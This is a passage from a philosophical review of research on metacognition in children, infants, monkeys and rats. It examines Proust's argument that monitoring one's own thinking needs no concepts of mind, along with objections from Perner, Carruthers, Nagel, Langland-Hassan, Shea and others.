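Balcomb and Gerken (2008), in *Three-year-old children can access their own memory to guide responses*, adapted an opt-out task used with monkeys. Children aged three and a half watched a film that paired unfamiliar animals with objects, such as a fire truck. They then saw each animal and either touched it to take a memory test or touched an arrow to skip the test. Later, they had to take the test for every animal, including those they had skipped.

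In the first experiment, children were right about 80 percent of the animals they had accepted and 61 percent of those they had skipped, an effect of 0.53 standard deviations. In the second, children decided whether to take each test before seeing the possible answers. They were right about 78 percent of the animals they had accepted and 56 percent of those they had skipped, an effect of 0.68. Each comparison included only 16 children, because many others had accepted every test and a few had skipped every one.

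Balcomb and Gerken tested another group straight after the film, with no chance to skip, to check whether children had done worse on the skipped animals because they answered those questions later and had forgotten more by then. This group averaged 64 percent, well below the 78 percent for accepted animals in the second experiment. This suggests that children in the second experiment had chosen the animals they remembered better.

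Lyons and Ghetti (2012), in *I Don't Want to Pick! Introspection on Uncertainty Supports Early Strategic Behavior*, asked children aged three to five to pick out an object, such as a bed, from two blurred drawings. The children tended to withhold answers they reported being unsure about. Lyons and Ghetti think children do this by reflecting on their own uncertainty. But they had first trained the children to use a confidence scale, and Proust objects that this taught the children to connect their feelings with words.

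Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015), in *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, therefore gave no feedback during practice. They showed 82 children pictures broken up into coarse mosaics. Children pressed a green button if they knew what a picture showed and a red one to skip it. They correctly named 71 percent of the pictures they accepted but, when asked later, only 7 percent of those they skipped.

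The same children took three false-belief tests, which assess whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue. In one, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another character moves it. The child has to say where the first character will look for it. Three-year-olds answered 35 percent of the questions correctly and five-year-olds 75 percent.

Bernard and colleagues measured how well each child used the buttons by subtracting her accuracy on skipped pictures from her accuracy on accepted ones. The average difference was 63 percentage points both for children who passed the false-belief tests and for those who failed. Across 68 children, the correlation between button use and false-belief performance was only 0.08. With this sample size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.31, which rules out a strong relationship but not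 a modest one. *The medium helps the message* tested whether children endorse statements that are easier to hear, and also found that their choices were unrelated to their false-belief scores.

Even so, children who fail a false-belief test may still have a concept of knowledge. In their instructions, Bernard and colleagues asked children whether they knew what a picture was, and Gliga and Southgate say that children start to use "know" correctly at around three. Some children in the study may have used this concept to decide which button to press.

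### Reports that lag behind behaviour

In 2013, Markus Paulus, Proust and Beate Sodian found that children's behaviour differed from their reports within the same trials. Children aged three and a half answered memory questions and rated their confidence on a scale of smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. But when they had remembered correctly, they looked longer at the faces that stood for high confidence.

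*Preschoolers Can Reflect on What They Don’t Know*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of 81 preschoolers. Four- and five-year-olds reported less confidence in wrong memories than in right ones, but three-year-olds did not.

The way adults ask may explain part of this delay. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim and colleagues (2016) studied three- and four-year-olds who had only partial information about a hidden object. The children often held back from telling another person what it was, yet claimed to know when the experimenter asked them directly. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* reports that even three-year-olds can judge their own knowledge in words when asked appropriately. If so, conceptual metacognition may begin earlier than the older tests suggested, which would shorten the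 period in which children seem to have only procedural metacognition.

*Toddlers' visual exploration during decisions predicts uncertainty monitoring* (2024) and *Two-year-olds’ visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring* (2025) report that the way toddlers looked at the options while deciding predicted how well they monitored their uncertainty or memory a year later. This fits the idea that conceptual metacognition grows out of procedural metacognition, but more attentive children might simply do better at both ages. The 2025 study also notes that it is unclear what infants' requests for help measure, and cites evidence that children aged two and a half ask for help more often after a wrong memory decision than after a right one.

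### Conflict and learned avoidance

Some explanations of these findings don't involve self-evaluation. An infant might turn to her parent simply because neither box attracts her strongly enough to make her point. Goupil and colleagues reply that, if so, the control group should have turned to their parents more often on hard trials. Fifteen control infants sometimes turned to their parents, but no more often when the task was harder. This is evidence against an automatic reaction, but not against one learned during training.

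In Balcomb and Gerken's second experiment, no answers were on the screen when children decided whether to skip, so competition between visible answers can't explain their decisions. But response conflict could still explain the brain recordings. An infant who looks left just as she registers a face on the right has two competing responses, and that competition might produce the change in voltage.

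Another possibility is that infants learn which trials tend to go badly and avoid them, as in Le Pelley's simulations of animals. The 20-month-olds had little chance to learn this, because they had at most two trials at each level of difficulty. They also did not ask for help more often as the test went on. They had learned to ask only on trials where they had not seen the toy hidden, yet when they had seen it hidden, those who could ask for help were still more accurate than the control group (69 percent compared with 57).

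Infants may instead have learned at home to turn to a parent whenever they are in the state that accompanies uncertainty. Goupil and colleagues' results do not rule this out, but this possibility is hardly an objection to Proust, who also thinks that creatures learn to use internal signals of likely success or failure.

### Weak memories and late recall

An infant with a strong memory of where the toy is may be both more likely to choose the right box and more willing to keep searching it, without needing to evaluate her memory. Goupil and Kouider argue that, in that case, infants should have searched less after longer delays, as their memories faded, but delay alone had no significant effect. Gliga and Southgate point to the more telling finding that infants gave up sooner after a wrong choice at the shortest delay than at longer delays, when their memories should have been weaker.

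Gliga and Southgate suggest another explanation, which fits this pattern. An infant might point impulsively, then remember where the toy is and lose interest in the box she chose. This would happen mainly after short delays, when she still has a memory to recover. The explanation would also account for why infants in the second experiment switched boxes. They would be thinking about where the biscuit was, not about whether they had chosen well. Researchers could test this by checking whether infants glance at the other box before they stop searching.

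Late recall does not explain why the 20-month-olds asked for help, because an infant who remembered the location could just point to it. But infants might turn to a parent whenever no location comes to mind. Likewise, Bernard and colleagues' preschoolers could have pressed the green button whenever they thought of a name for the picture. Self-evaluation has the advantage of being a single explanation for all these results, but none of the experiments rules out a combination of simpler ones. Researchers also dispute whether skipping a trial is ever more than a response to its difficulty.

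### Early mindreading

The remaining objection is that infants do evaluate themselves but already have concepts of mind. In *Psychological reasoning in infancy*, Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review evidence that infants understand other people's actions in terms of mental states. In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise found that 12-month-olds turned to the better-informed adult when they needed information. If infants can represent what others know, they may also be able to represent what they themselves know.

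Bernard and colleagues' low correlation does not answer this objection, because their false-belief tests required children to understand and answer questions, and such tests may miss an earlier, nonverbal understanding. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children aged three to six and found that the younger ones did as well as the older ones when they did not have to set aside their own knowledge. Passing a test may not prove that a child understands belief, either. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, discuss the puzzling finding that children who start to pass false-belief tests also start to fail similar tests in which the character's belief is true. One explanation is that these children do not yet understand belief and are using a simple rule that people who have not seen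 something will get it wrong.

Bernard and colleagues reply that toddlers may pass nonverbal false-belief tests by using cues from behaviour, without representing beliefs. Gliga and Southgate also mention that infants between 12 and 18 months do not seem to recognize themselves in a mirror, which some psychologists take as a sign that infants of this age have no concept of themselves as thinkers. But this is weak evidence, because recognizing one's face is a different ability from understanding that one has thoughts.

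If infants do have concepts of mind, we can't infer from their age that self-evaluation is possible without such concepts. Proust could still argue that infants do not use these concepts when they search for a toy or ask for help. Bernard and colleagues suggest testing whether young children who do better on nonverbal false-belief tests are also better at monitoring their own perception. A strong correlation would count against Proust's view, though it could also arise because some children pay more attention in both tasks.

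## Proust's case that monitoring needs no thought about thought

Proust also argues that procedural monitoring never needs concepts of mind, because the brain can predict whether a mental activity will succeed from how the activity is going. This argument does not depend on when children begin to understand minds. She develops it most fully in her book *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013).

### The argument in steps

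One can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive activity.
2. To monitor and control an activity, a system needs a signal that predicts whether the activity will succeed, and the signal has to affect what the system does next.
3. Cognitive activity itself produces such signals, for example in how fast and how coherently it runs.
4. A system can learn to use these signals without representing what a thought is about, or that it is a thought.
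5. A metarepresentation represents a thought as a thought, including what it is about.
6. Therefore, metacognition does not require metarepresentation.

Monists such as Carruthers reject the first premise because they think it defines "metacognition" too broadly. In *The Meanings of Metacognition* (2014), the philosopher Jennifer Nagel considers it partly arbitrary how broadly this technical term is defined. Proust could give up the word and still claim that animals evaluate their own thinking without concepts of mind, because that claim depends on the premises about signals.

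Proust also argues that metarepresentation is not enough for self-evaluation. A student who thinks "I believe that the answer is 42" has attributed a belief to herself but has not checked it. In the 2013 book, Proust says such a thought only repeats the student's first evaluation.

In an interview with Richard Marshall, Proust adds that people usually have to start a task before they can sense whether they will succeed. If evaluating oneself were just attributing a mental state to oneself, she says, there would be no need to start. But her opponents can reply that starting the task provides evidence for the attribution, just as a chess coach has to watch a student play before judging how good the student is.

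### What metarepresentation lacks and what it adds

In *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, Proust (2007) argues that the two capacities have different functions. She identifies three features that metacognition has and metarepresentation lacks, and two for which the reverse is true.

| Feature | Found in | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contiguity | Metacognition | The activity directly causes its own evaluation |
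| Epistemic transparency | Metacognition | The thinker is engaged with the thought itself, not just with a report of it |
| Procedural reflexivity | Metacognition | The system uses feedback from its own activity without representing that the feedback is about itself |
| Open-ended recursion | Metarepresentation | Thoughts about thoughts can be about further thoughts, without limit |
| Free use in inference | Metarepresentation | The thought can combine with any other belief to support a conclusion |

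The woman trying to name an actor has a feeling of knowing because of the search she is carrying out, but a historian can think about what Napoleon believed before Waterloo even though only a long chain of documents connects her to his beliefs. People can also represent a thought without understanding it. For example, a patient can know that her doctor believes she has "idiopathic urticaria" without knowing what that is.

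In *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?* (2003), Proust described the reflexive feature as a system monitoring its own feedback using quantitative cues. The speed of a search is one such cue, and a system can respond to it without any thought like "this is my search".

The woman can also think that her friend believes she has forgotten the name, and so on to any depth, but she has no feeling of knowing about her feeling of knowing. If she believes she is bad at names, she can combine this with the belief that she will meet ten new people tonight and decide to take notes, but her feeling of knowing mainly affects the search that produced it.

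These differences are good evidence that noetic feelings are not conceptual judgments about one's own mind, but weaker evidence that they are not metarepresentations of any kind. Seeing a cup is not recursive either, and a creature may be unable to use what it sees in every inference, but seeing the cup still represents it. A feeling might likewise represent a mental state in a limited, nonconceptual way.

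### A choice with two accumulators

Proust uses what she calls a double accumulator model to explain how a brain could monitor a choice. An accumulator adds up evidence over time. In her model, one accumulator gathers evidence for each possible answer, and a second uses the animal's record of success and failure to adjust how much confidence the animal needs before it acts.

Suppose a monkey has to classify a pattern of dots as dense or sparse and may decline the trial. Each glimpse of the pattern adds a point to the total for either "dense" or "sparse". The monkey reaches an answer when either total gets to 10, and its confidence is the difference between the totals. It gives that answer only if its confidence meets a threshold, which starts at 4. Otherwise it declines. These numbers are invented, and so is the rule given below for changing the threshold.

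| Pattern | Points for "dense" | Points for "sparse" | Confidence | Response with a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dense | 10 | 2 | 8 | Answer "dense" |
| Fairly dense | 10 | 6 | 4 | Answer "dense" |
| Borderline | 10 | 9 | 1 | Decline |

Suppose also that the monkey has come to expect 70 percent success when its confidence is 4. After each such trial, the second accumulator adds 0.3 for a right answer and subtracts 0.7 for a wrong one. If the monkey is right seven times out of ten, the total is 7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = 0, and the threshold doesn't change. If it is right only five times, the total is 5 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.7 = −2, and the threshold rises to 5. The monkey will now decline the fairly dense pattern it would have classified before.

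The monkey has learned how far to trust a given amount of confidence, rather than anything about a particular density of dots, so it could apply this lesson to other tasks. In 2007 Nate Kornell and colleagues found similar transfer. Monkeys that had learned to signal uncertainty in one kind of task immediately did so appropriately in new ones. This counts against the idea that they had just learned to avoid certain stimuli, although Perner would say that they had noticed that a trial was hard rather than that they were unsure.

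On Proust's account, an animal also has to combine its confidence with what is at stake. Proust cites a 2014 experiment in which monkeys classified dot patterns to earn tokens. They lost all their saved tokens if they answered wrong, but they could pause to cash them in before answering. They often did so when a pattern was hard to classify. They then had to wait and still had to answer, so they could not have been cashing in to avoid a hard trial. However, they had been trained on the task, so they might have learned which combinations of patterns and tokens made cashing in worthwhile.

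### Confidence in the rat brain

The best-known evidence for such a mechanism comes from rats. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and choose one of two ports, depending on which odour was stronger. While the rats waited to see if they would get a reward, the experimenters recorded the activity of single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex.

The firing of about a fifth of the neurons predicted whether the rat had chosen correctly. Some fired more when the choice was likely to be wrong and others when it was likely to be right. Their firing differed between right and wrong choices even when the odour mixture was the same, so they were not responding to the odour alone.

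To see how this could happen, suppose a mixture is 70 percent odour A, and the rat should choose port A whenever the mixture is more than 50 percent A. The rat's impression of the mixture varies from trial to trial. If the mixture seems to be 70 percent A, the rat chooses correctly, and its impression is 20 points from the boundary. If it seems to be 48 percent A, the rat wrongly chooses port B, but its impression is only 2 points from the boundary. So before the rat learns the outcome, the distance from the boundary gives it some indication of whether it was right.

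In another version of the task, the reward came after a delay of several seconds, and the rats could give up waiting and start a new trial. They were more willing to wait when the model predicted higher confidence. In 2014 Armin Lak and colleagues temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex. The rats chose between odours as accurately as before, but their waiting times became a poorer guide to whether they had chosen correctly. The area therefore seems to help rats use confidence, and does not merely reflect it.

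Proust takes the recordings to show that the neurons predict accuracy rather than reward. Kepecs and colleagues found that simple associations between odours and rewards could not readily explain the activity. But if every right choice earns the same drink, a rat's expected reward rises and falls with its chance of being right, so the neurons could be predicting reward on the basis of confidence. As with memory searches, changing the reward but not the difficulty could help show whether the neurons predict accuracy or reward.

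Kepecs and colleagues noted that others had thought confidence estimates required metacognition, but took their own results to show that such estimates are available in the ordinary process of making a decision. This interpretation is awkward for Proust because, although the rats' confidence would support her claim that no concepts are needed, it may not be a separate act of self-evaluation.

### Properties of the process

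Proust's third and fourth premises depend on the distinction between a thought's content and its vehicle. Someone who tunes a radio to a station in a language she does not know can tell from the crackle that reception is poor. The crackle is a property of the signal, so she does not need to understand the broadcast. Proust thinks noetic feelings work similarly. In *How does metacognition work?* she lists cues the brain can use: how soon neural activity begins, how intense it is and how coherent it stays. Activity that remains incoherent, for example, predicts failure.

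Carruthers also denies that people have direct access to their own attitudes, but he thinks they infer these attitudes from what they sense and already believe. Proust thinks that predicting success does not require even this inference.

The rat recordings support this claim less strongly than Proust suggests. They show that some neurons carry a signal of confidence, but not that the brain works out that confidence from the speed or coherence of other neurons. Confidence depends in the odour example on how far the rat's impression is from the boundary between the two odours, and in the dot example on how much more evidence there is for one answer than for the other. Neither quantity is a property of the process in the way that speed is.

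Still, the monkey's confidence contains little information about its answer. A difference of 1 could come from ten points for "dense" and nine for "sparse", or from the reverse. The second accumulator receives the same number either way, so it could adjust the threshold without information about which answer the monkey gave. This is enough to support Proust's claim that monitoring does not need to represent the content of the thought it evaluates, but not her stronger claim that monitoring uses only properties of the vehicle.

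People probably use both kinds of information. In 2014 Roozbeh Kiani, Leah Corthell and Michael Shadlen found that people's certainty about which way dots were moving depended on both the strength of the evidence and how long they had taken to decide. Decision time is a clear example of a vehicle property.

In her 2013 book, Proust gives another argument that feelings do not represent particular mental states. People use ease of processing to evaluate many kinds of thinking, including some it is a poor guide to, such as predicting what they will remember later. If the feeling of ease represented a particular state, such as remembering, people should not apply it so freely to other states.

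Nagel replies that even if a feeling has no fixed meaning, it may guide thought only when the person takes it to be about one of their own mental states. In the assertiveness experiment, for example, people stopped treating the difficulty of recall as evidence about themselves when they blamed it on music. She thinks the procedural knowledge Proust describes always depends on such beliefs about what a feeling is about.

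That experiment shows that adults can use a belief about the cause of a feeling to disregard it, but not that they need such a belief to use the feeling. Nagel also compares learning what ease means to a cat learning that the sound of a can opener means food. This seems to help Proust, since the cat can learn the connection without a concept of a can opener. But Proust's own argument fits badly with her later view that each feeling belongs to a particular task, because people cannot be applying a single feeling of ease to everything if there is no such feeling.

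### The same computation in silicon

The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, objects that the double accumulator is a computational model, which can run in different materials. Suppose a robot has the same two accumulators as the monkey. It gathers points for each answer, adjusts its threshold in the same way and declines the same trials. Since the robot has no neurons, its second accumulator cannot represent properties of neurons.

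The second accumulators in the robot and the monkey do the same job, so it would be odd for them to represent different things. Langland-Hassan concludes that the monkey's second accumulator does not represent neural properties either. The values in the computation matter, and it is incidental that neurons carry it out. He suggests it would be more natural to say that the accumulator represents the content of the states it evaluates.

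The objection works against the claim that a feeling represents neural activity as such. Proust sometimes talks this way, as when she says that the brain uses only neural dynamics to predict success. But a defender of her view can describe the vehicle more abstractly, in terms of speed and coherence. A robot can also be slower than usual to reach an answer, and its evidence can swing between two answers. These properties do not depend on what the system is made of, and they are still different from the content of the answer.

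This reply is compatible with Proust's explanation that she calls such cues "neural" because they come from processing rather than from an analysis of content. She could accept it with little change to her position, because her argument against metarepresentation does not require the relevant properties to be biological.

However, it does not show what the signal represents. Langland-Hassan mentions the philosopher Nicholas Shea's proposal that some brain signals represent other representations without using concepts. On this view, what a signal represents depends on its function and on how later processes use it. The monkey's confidence might then represent that its answer is well supported. If Shea is right, Proust is wrong that monitoring involves no metarepresentation, but she could still be right that it requires no concepts of mind.

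### Swatting flies and keeping one's balance

Another objection is that Proust's account makes metacognition too common. A passenger standing on a bus keeps her balance because her brain predicts how her body will move, compares the prediction with signals from her muscles and inner ear, and corrects for any difference. This is monitoring and control without concepts of mind, but it would be strange to say that she is thinking about her own thinking, or even evaluating it. Langland-Hassan makes the same point with swatting flies and jumping rope, which also depend on unconscious prediction and comparison.

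One reply is that control systems operate at different levels and only some of them evaluate cognition. The 2013 book requires one subsystem to evaluate or represent another that is carrying out a cognitive task. Nagel describes a case that this requirement rules out. As it gets dark, the brain relies less on sight and more on touch and hearing. It adjusts the balance almost perfectly, and apparently needs no separate system to check how reliable each sense is. When vision becomes less precise, neurons respond to an object in a more scattered way, which automatically reduces their influence on the combined estimate.

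But requiring a separate system for evaluation does not rule out balance as a case of metacognition, since one part of the brain may well check movements that another part has started. Proust therefore needs to say what the evaluation is for. The system that keeps the passenger upright regulates her posture, whereas a system that monitors a memory search regulates an attempt to get information.

When the novelist R. Scott Bakker asked Proust about squinting, she replied that it expresses metacognitive monitoring because it is a way of trying to see better. The reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light does not, because its function is to protect the eye. On her view, metacognition differs from other kinds of control in its function, even if it uses the same sort of feedback loop.

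This answers the examples of balance, fly-swatting and jumping rope, but it fits the pupil less well than she suggests, because the pupil's size also affects how sharply we see. The lens of the eye is an even harder case, because it changes shape when an image is blurred in order to provide better visual information. If any system that regulates the quality of information is metacognitive, the focusing reflex seems to qualify.

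Proust can reply that metacognitive control must also respond flexibly to the value of information. The lens responds to blur in much the same way whatever is at stake, while the monkeys with tokens also took into account what they could lose. The distinction is reasonable, but flexibility comes in degrees, so there may be no sharp boundary between metacognition and simpler forms of control.

Proust could also require that the evaluation be felt. That would exclude the adjustment of the eye's lens, which people do not feel, but include a feeling of knowing, which can affect a decision to keep searching. Nagel's example suggests that the feeling would itself have to influence the response. As it gets dark, a person may feel that seeing has become harder, but that feeling does not cause her brain to rely more on touch.

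Requiring metacognition to involve conscious feeling would rule out most automatic processes, but it would make the animal evidence much less useful to Proust. Kornell, whose work with monkeys supports Proust in other ways, thinks conscious feelings are unnecessary to explain how animals perform in these experiments. Proust also counts squinting as a sign of metacognitive monitoring whether or not the person notices it, so she cannot consistently require feeling for all metacognition. Her better defence is that the evaluation must concern information and guide behaviour flexibly. A rat's brain might make such an evaluation even if the rat feels nothing.

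## Whether a noetic feeling is about one's mind or about the task

A creature that evaluates information flexibly could be evaluating the problem rather than its own ability to solve it. Someone who skips a crossword clue because it is hard has made a judgment about the clue. If noetic feelings work like this, they may not require concepts of mind because they are not about the mind. Proust would then be right that animals can have noetic feelings but wrong to call them self-evaluation.

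### Cause, indication, function and interpretation

The word "about" can refer to several relations. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off, and the cause is steam from a kettle. If the alarm goes off mainly when someone burns toast, it reliably indicates burnt toast. Its function is still to detect fires, and the owner may think the noise means the battery is low. We call it a false alarm because there is no fire, so we use the alarm's function to judge whether it is mistaken.

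The familiarity of a question may cause a feeling of knowing, which usually indicates that the person will recognize the answer. She may take the feeling to mean that she has a good memory or that the question is easy. The dispute is mainly about what the feeling has the function of representing, rather than what causes it, what it indicates or how she interprets it. One way to compare the proposals is to ask when the feeling would be mistaken under each.

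Suppose a quiz host asks Anna and Ben for the capital of Burkina Faso. Anna learned at school that it is Ouagadougou, and Ben never did. Neither can name the city at first, but Anna feels that she knows it and Ben feels that he does not. Both feelings seem correct, although the question is the same.

Now suppose Ben has recently read several articles about the country, none of which mentioned its capital. The country's name seems familiar, so he feels that he knows the capital, but this feeling seems mistaken. The table compares this case with three in which Anna has a strong feeling of knowing.

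| What the feeling might represent | Anna learned the right answer | Ben never learned it | Anna learned a wrong answer | Anna learned the right answer, but the host's card is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people would find this easy | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Answering will earn the reward | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| An answer is in memory | Correct | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
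| I know the right answer | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| My body is in a certain state | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

### Hard questions and hot rooms

In 2012 Perner argued that an animal in an opt-out task may be judging the trial to be difficult, not judging itself to be uncertain. Langland-Hassan calls this "Perner's Challenge". Judgments of difficulty do depend on the animal's own states and abilities, but Perner pointed out that many judgments about the world depend in the same way on the person making them. For example, "this room is hot" depends partly on the speaker's body and "that person is attractive" on her tastes, but neither is a judgment about her mind.

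Kornell's monkeys signalled uncertainty appropriately as soon as they were given new tasks, but they could have been recognizing the difficulty of those tasks too. Psychologists try to rule out simpler explanations by requiring that an animal not respond to an "environmental cue". Langland-Hassan replies that we first need to know whether difficulty is such a cue. If it is, existing experiments fail the requirement, and if it isn't, someone has to explain how it differs from a cue like the heat of a room.

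He applies the same point to Proust's accumulator model. The second accumulator can be described as adjusting either how confident the monkey must be before it answers or how difficult a pattern it will attempt. In the earlier example, the monkey's confidence was 8, 4 and 1 for the three patterns, with a threshold of 4. If we define difficulty as 10 minus confidence, the patterns have difficulties of 2, 6 and 9, and the monkey attempts those up to 6. If the confidence threshold rises to 5, the monkey attempts only patterns with a difficulty of 5 or less. The two descriptions predict the same response on every trial, so the monkey's choices in this task are not evidence for one over the other.

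However, difficulty in this sense depends on the animal and the occasion as well as the pattern. The same pattern can produce totals of 10 and 6 on one trial and 10 and 9 on another, because the monkey's glimpses of it vary. Proust makes a similar point about Kepecs's rats, whose confidence differed between right and wrong choices about the same odour.

The same is true of Anna and Ben. If Anna's feeling represented how hard the question is for people in general, it would be mistaken, since few people know the capital of Burkina Faso. A better version of Perner's view is that Anna's feeling represents the question as easy for her and Ben's represents it as hard for him. Both feelings are then correct in the original case, and they differ because Anna and Ben have learned different things.

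Their feelings still need not be about their memories, because a judgment can depend on a fact without representing it. A child who says "it's raining" is right or wrong depending on the weather where she is, even if she isn't thinking about where she is. Likewise, whether Ben's feeling is right might depend on his memory even if the feeling doesn't represent it. Perner's challenge is therefore a strong objection to the claim that these feelings must represent the mind. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they evaluate the person's cognition, because whether a question is hard for Ben depends on his cognition in a way that the heat of a room does not.

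### Rewards and open questions

Between 2017 and 2019, Carruthers argued that feelings such as surprise, curiosity and uncertainty are directed at the world and prompt action. According to Proust, he accepts that these emotions help control mental actions, such as keeping attention on something, but denies that they monitor how well those actions are going.

He treats curiosity as a questioning attitude. On this view, a tourist who asks her guide what a bird is wants to find out about the bird and need not think about what the guide knows. Likewise, a starving bee can be moved by the question of where nectar is without having the concept of knowledge.

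This explanation suits curiosity. But a question cannot be true or false, so treating Ben's strong feeling as only a questioning attitude would explain why he searches his memory but not why the feeling seems mistaken.

Carruthers has a different explanation for uncertainty. In 2012 he and Brendan Ritchie asked whether uncertainty feels bad because one might be wrong or because one might miss a reward. Carruthers and Williams favour something like the second answer when they treat uncertainty as an estimate of risk. On this view, Anna's feeling of knowing is mistaken if the host's card is wrong, because her correct answer will not earn the reward. This seems wrong, since the mistake is on the card. Carruthers could reply that her feeling was a reasonable estimate that turned out badly, like a forecast of a 90 percent chance of sun on a day when it rains.

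Changing only the payoff is a clearer test, as with memory searches. If the host announced that any answer would win the prize, Ben would risk nothing by answering, but he would presumably still feel that he did not know the capital. This is a good reason to distinguish the feeling from an estimate of risk, at least in adults.

Proust also points to evidence that animals value information. They choose an option that signals whether food is coming, even though the choice does not make food more likely and reduces the amount they get. Carruthers accepts that satisfying curiosity is itself rewarding for animals. But if information is a reward, an animal estimating its risk of missing a reward may be estimating whether its search for information will fail, which is close to what Proust thinks noetic feelings evaluate.

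### Expressing an opportunity to remember

Proust wrote in 2019 that evaluations of one's own memory "bear on first-order states" but "do not refer to them". People experience such an evaluation as "this is difficult" or "this looks correct", not merely as a fact about themselves. She therefore agrees with Perner about how these feelings often seem. But in 2015 she had said that when someone cannot remember last night's dinner, that person's feeling is about their present disposition to remember it.

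These statements conflict if a feeling can only be about something by referring to it, but not if the disposition merely determines whether the feeling is correct. Someone who shouts "Fire!" may not have any particular fire in mind, but she is wrong if nothing is burning.

On this interpretation, Ben's strong feeling expresses an opportunity to remember the capital, and is mistaken because he has no such opportunity. A weak feeling can be mistaken too. If Anna has not heard of Burkina Faso for years, she may feel that searching is hopeless when she would have succeeded.

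Proust calls a feeling "integral" if it carries information about how the task will turn out, and "incidental" if it doesn't because its cues are irrelevant to the task. This distinction is separate from whether the feeling is correct. Ben's feeling is integral because it comes from familiarity, which is normally a valid cue, yet it is mistaken. Suppose that a slight vibration of Anna's seat makes her feel that she knows the answer, much as a vibration made people in an earlier experiment more likely to call an item "old". If she does know the answer, her feeling is correct but still incidental.

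Proust also argues that feelings need not be about mental states. In a passage Nagel quotes from her 2013 book, she writes that "aboutness is not needed" for feelings to guide decisions, because the guidance is procedural. Nagel sees no conflict between guiding a procedure and being about something. A recipe, for example, guides a cook and is about eggs and flour. Proust can say that a feeling *could* guide a memory search without representing memory, but guiding the search is no evidence that it does not represent memory.

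### Bodily sensations and their interpretation

Jérôme Dokic compared noetic feelings to the sensations of a water diviner, as Arango-Muñoz (2014) explains in *Metacognitive Feelings, Self-Ascriptions and Mental Actions*. The diviner feels changes in his body that are supposed to vary reliably with the presence of underground water. Dokic thinks that a feeling of knowing is also a bodily experience, but that it varies with whether a memory can be retrieved, and that this gives it a further, derived content, roughly "I can do this".

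On Dokic's account, Ben's strong feeling is accurate as an experience of his body if his muscles have relaxed, but its derived content is mistaken because he cannot name the capital. Only the derived content explains what has gone wrong, so the body may help produce the evaluation without being what the evaluation is about. Proust similarly says that someone who cannot remember her dinner may be tensing a muscle in her brow, but her feeling is not about that muscle.

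Dokic used noetic feelings to explain a kind of self-knowledge that the philosopher Gareth Evans's theory leaves out. Evans proposed that someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war need only consider whether there will be one. This method, called the ascent routine, works for "Do you believe that Lima is the capital of Peru?" But it does not work for "Do you know what the capital of Peru is?" when a person answers "yes" before any city comes to mind. Dokic proposed that such a person relies on a feeling of knowing.

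Langland-Hassan thinks judgments of difficulty can extend Evans's method to cases where people do not know the answer. He suggests that people learn the rule "if a question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer." Ben could then get from a judgment about the question to a belief about himself, as long as he judged the question's difficulty by trying to answer it. Langland-Hassan can therefore agree with Perner that monkeys in opt-out tasks judge only the task. He still thinks the experiments are relevant to metacognition, because judging difficulty is an essential part of recognizing one's own ignorance, whereas judging that a room is hot is not. If he is right, procedural metacognition is part of the ability to judge one's own mind, rather than the distinct capacity that Proust describes.

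Arango-Muñoz objects that Dokic does not explain how people get from a bodily sensation to a particular belief about their minds. The same sensation can occur in many situations. A person's heart may race because she is close to an answer or because she has had too much coffee. Arango-Muñoz proposes that people interpret the feeling with the same capacity they use to understand other minds. This capacity takes into account how pleasant the feeling is and what the task is, and produces a belief such as "I know this".

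Arango-Muñoz also thinks that noetic feelings are nonconceptual in animals and infants but that some are conceptual in adults. A baby can feel certain of something, he says, but strictly speaking cannot have a feeling of knowing, because it lacks the concept of knowledge. Whether a feeling is conceptual affects when it counts as mistaken. If Anna learned the wrong capital and her feeling has the content "I know the answer", the feeling is mistaken, since nobody can know something false. A monkey that remembered the wrong picture might have a nonconceptual feeling that an answer was available, and that feeling would be correct.

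His evidence includes a 2004 experiment by Koriat and colleagues, in which people saw 60 word pairs and estimated how many they would remember after ten minutes, a day or a week. Those asked about only one interval gave similar estimates whatever its length. People did consider the interval when they compared several or when the question mentioned forgetting rather than remembering. But thinking about forgetting may have changed people's judgments without changing their feelings, as with Finn's finding about the same change of wording. A simpler explanation is that adults and monkeys have the same kind of feeling, and only adults interpret it as knowledge.

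### What the feeling is for

Shea argues in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that a feeling can represent one's own thinking without concepts. He counts a representation as metarepresentational if its correctness depends on a contentful feature of another mental representation or of a cognitive process. This is broader than Proust's definition, which requires representing a thought as a thought, so part of their disagreement is verbal. They also disagree about whether noetic feelings represent anything about one's thinking.

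Shea's main example is inference. The philosopher Paul Boghossian imagined a man who, whenever he thinks "I'm having so much fun", finds himself concluding that there is a lot of suffering in the world, even though the conclusion does not seem to him to follow. Shea suggests that the man lacks a feeling of reliability that normally accompanies inference.

This feeling can also vary between valid arguments. Suppose you learn that if a card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom, and that this card is green at the top. It seems obvious that this card is red at the bottom. Now suppose you learn that if a card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom, and that this card is not yellow at the bottom. It follows that this card is not blue at the top, but most people find this less obvious.

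Shea describes the content of the feeling of reliability as "this transition is reliable", meaning that the conclusion is likely to be correct if the premises are. He bases this on what the feeling correlates with and how the rest of the mind uses it. If an inference feels unreliable, a person has less confidence in the conclusion and is more likely to think again, which makes sense if the feeling reflects how reliable the inference is. The feeling of reliability is Shea's hypothesis, and the experiments he cites mostly concern the feeling of rightness, which is about a conclusion rather than the step leading to it.

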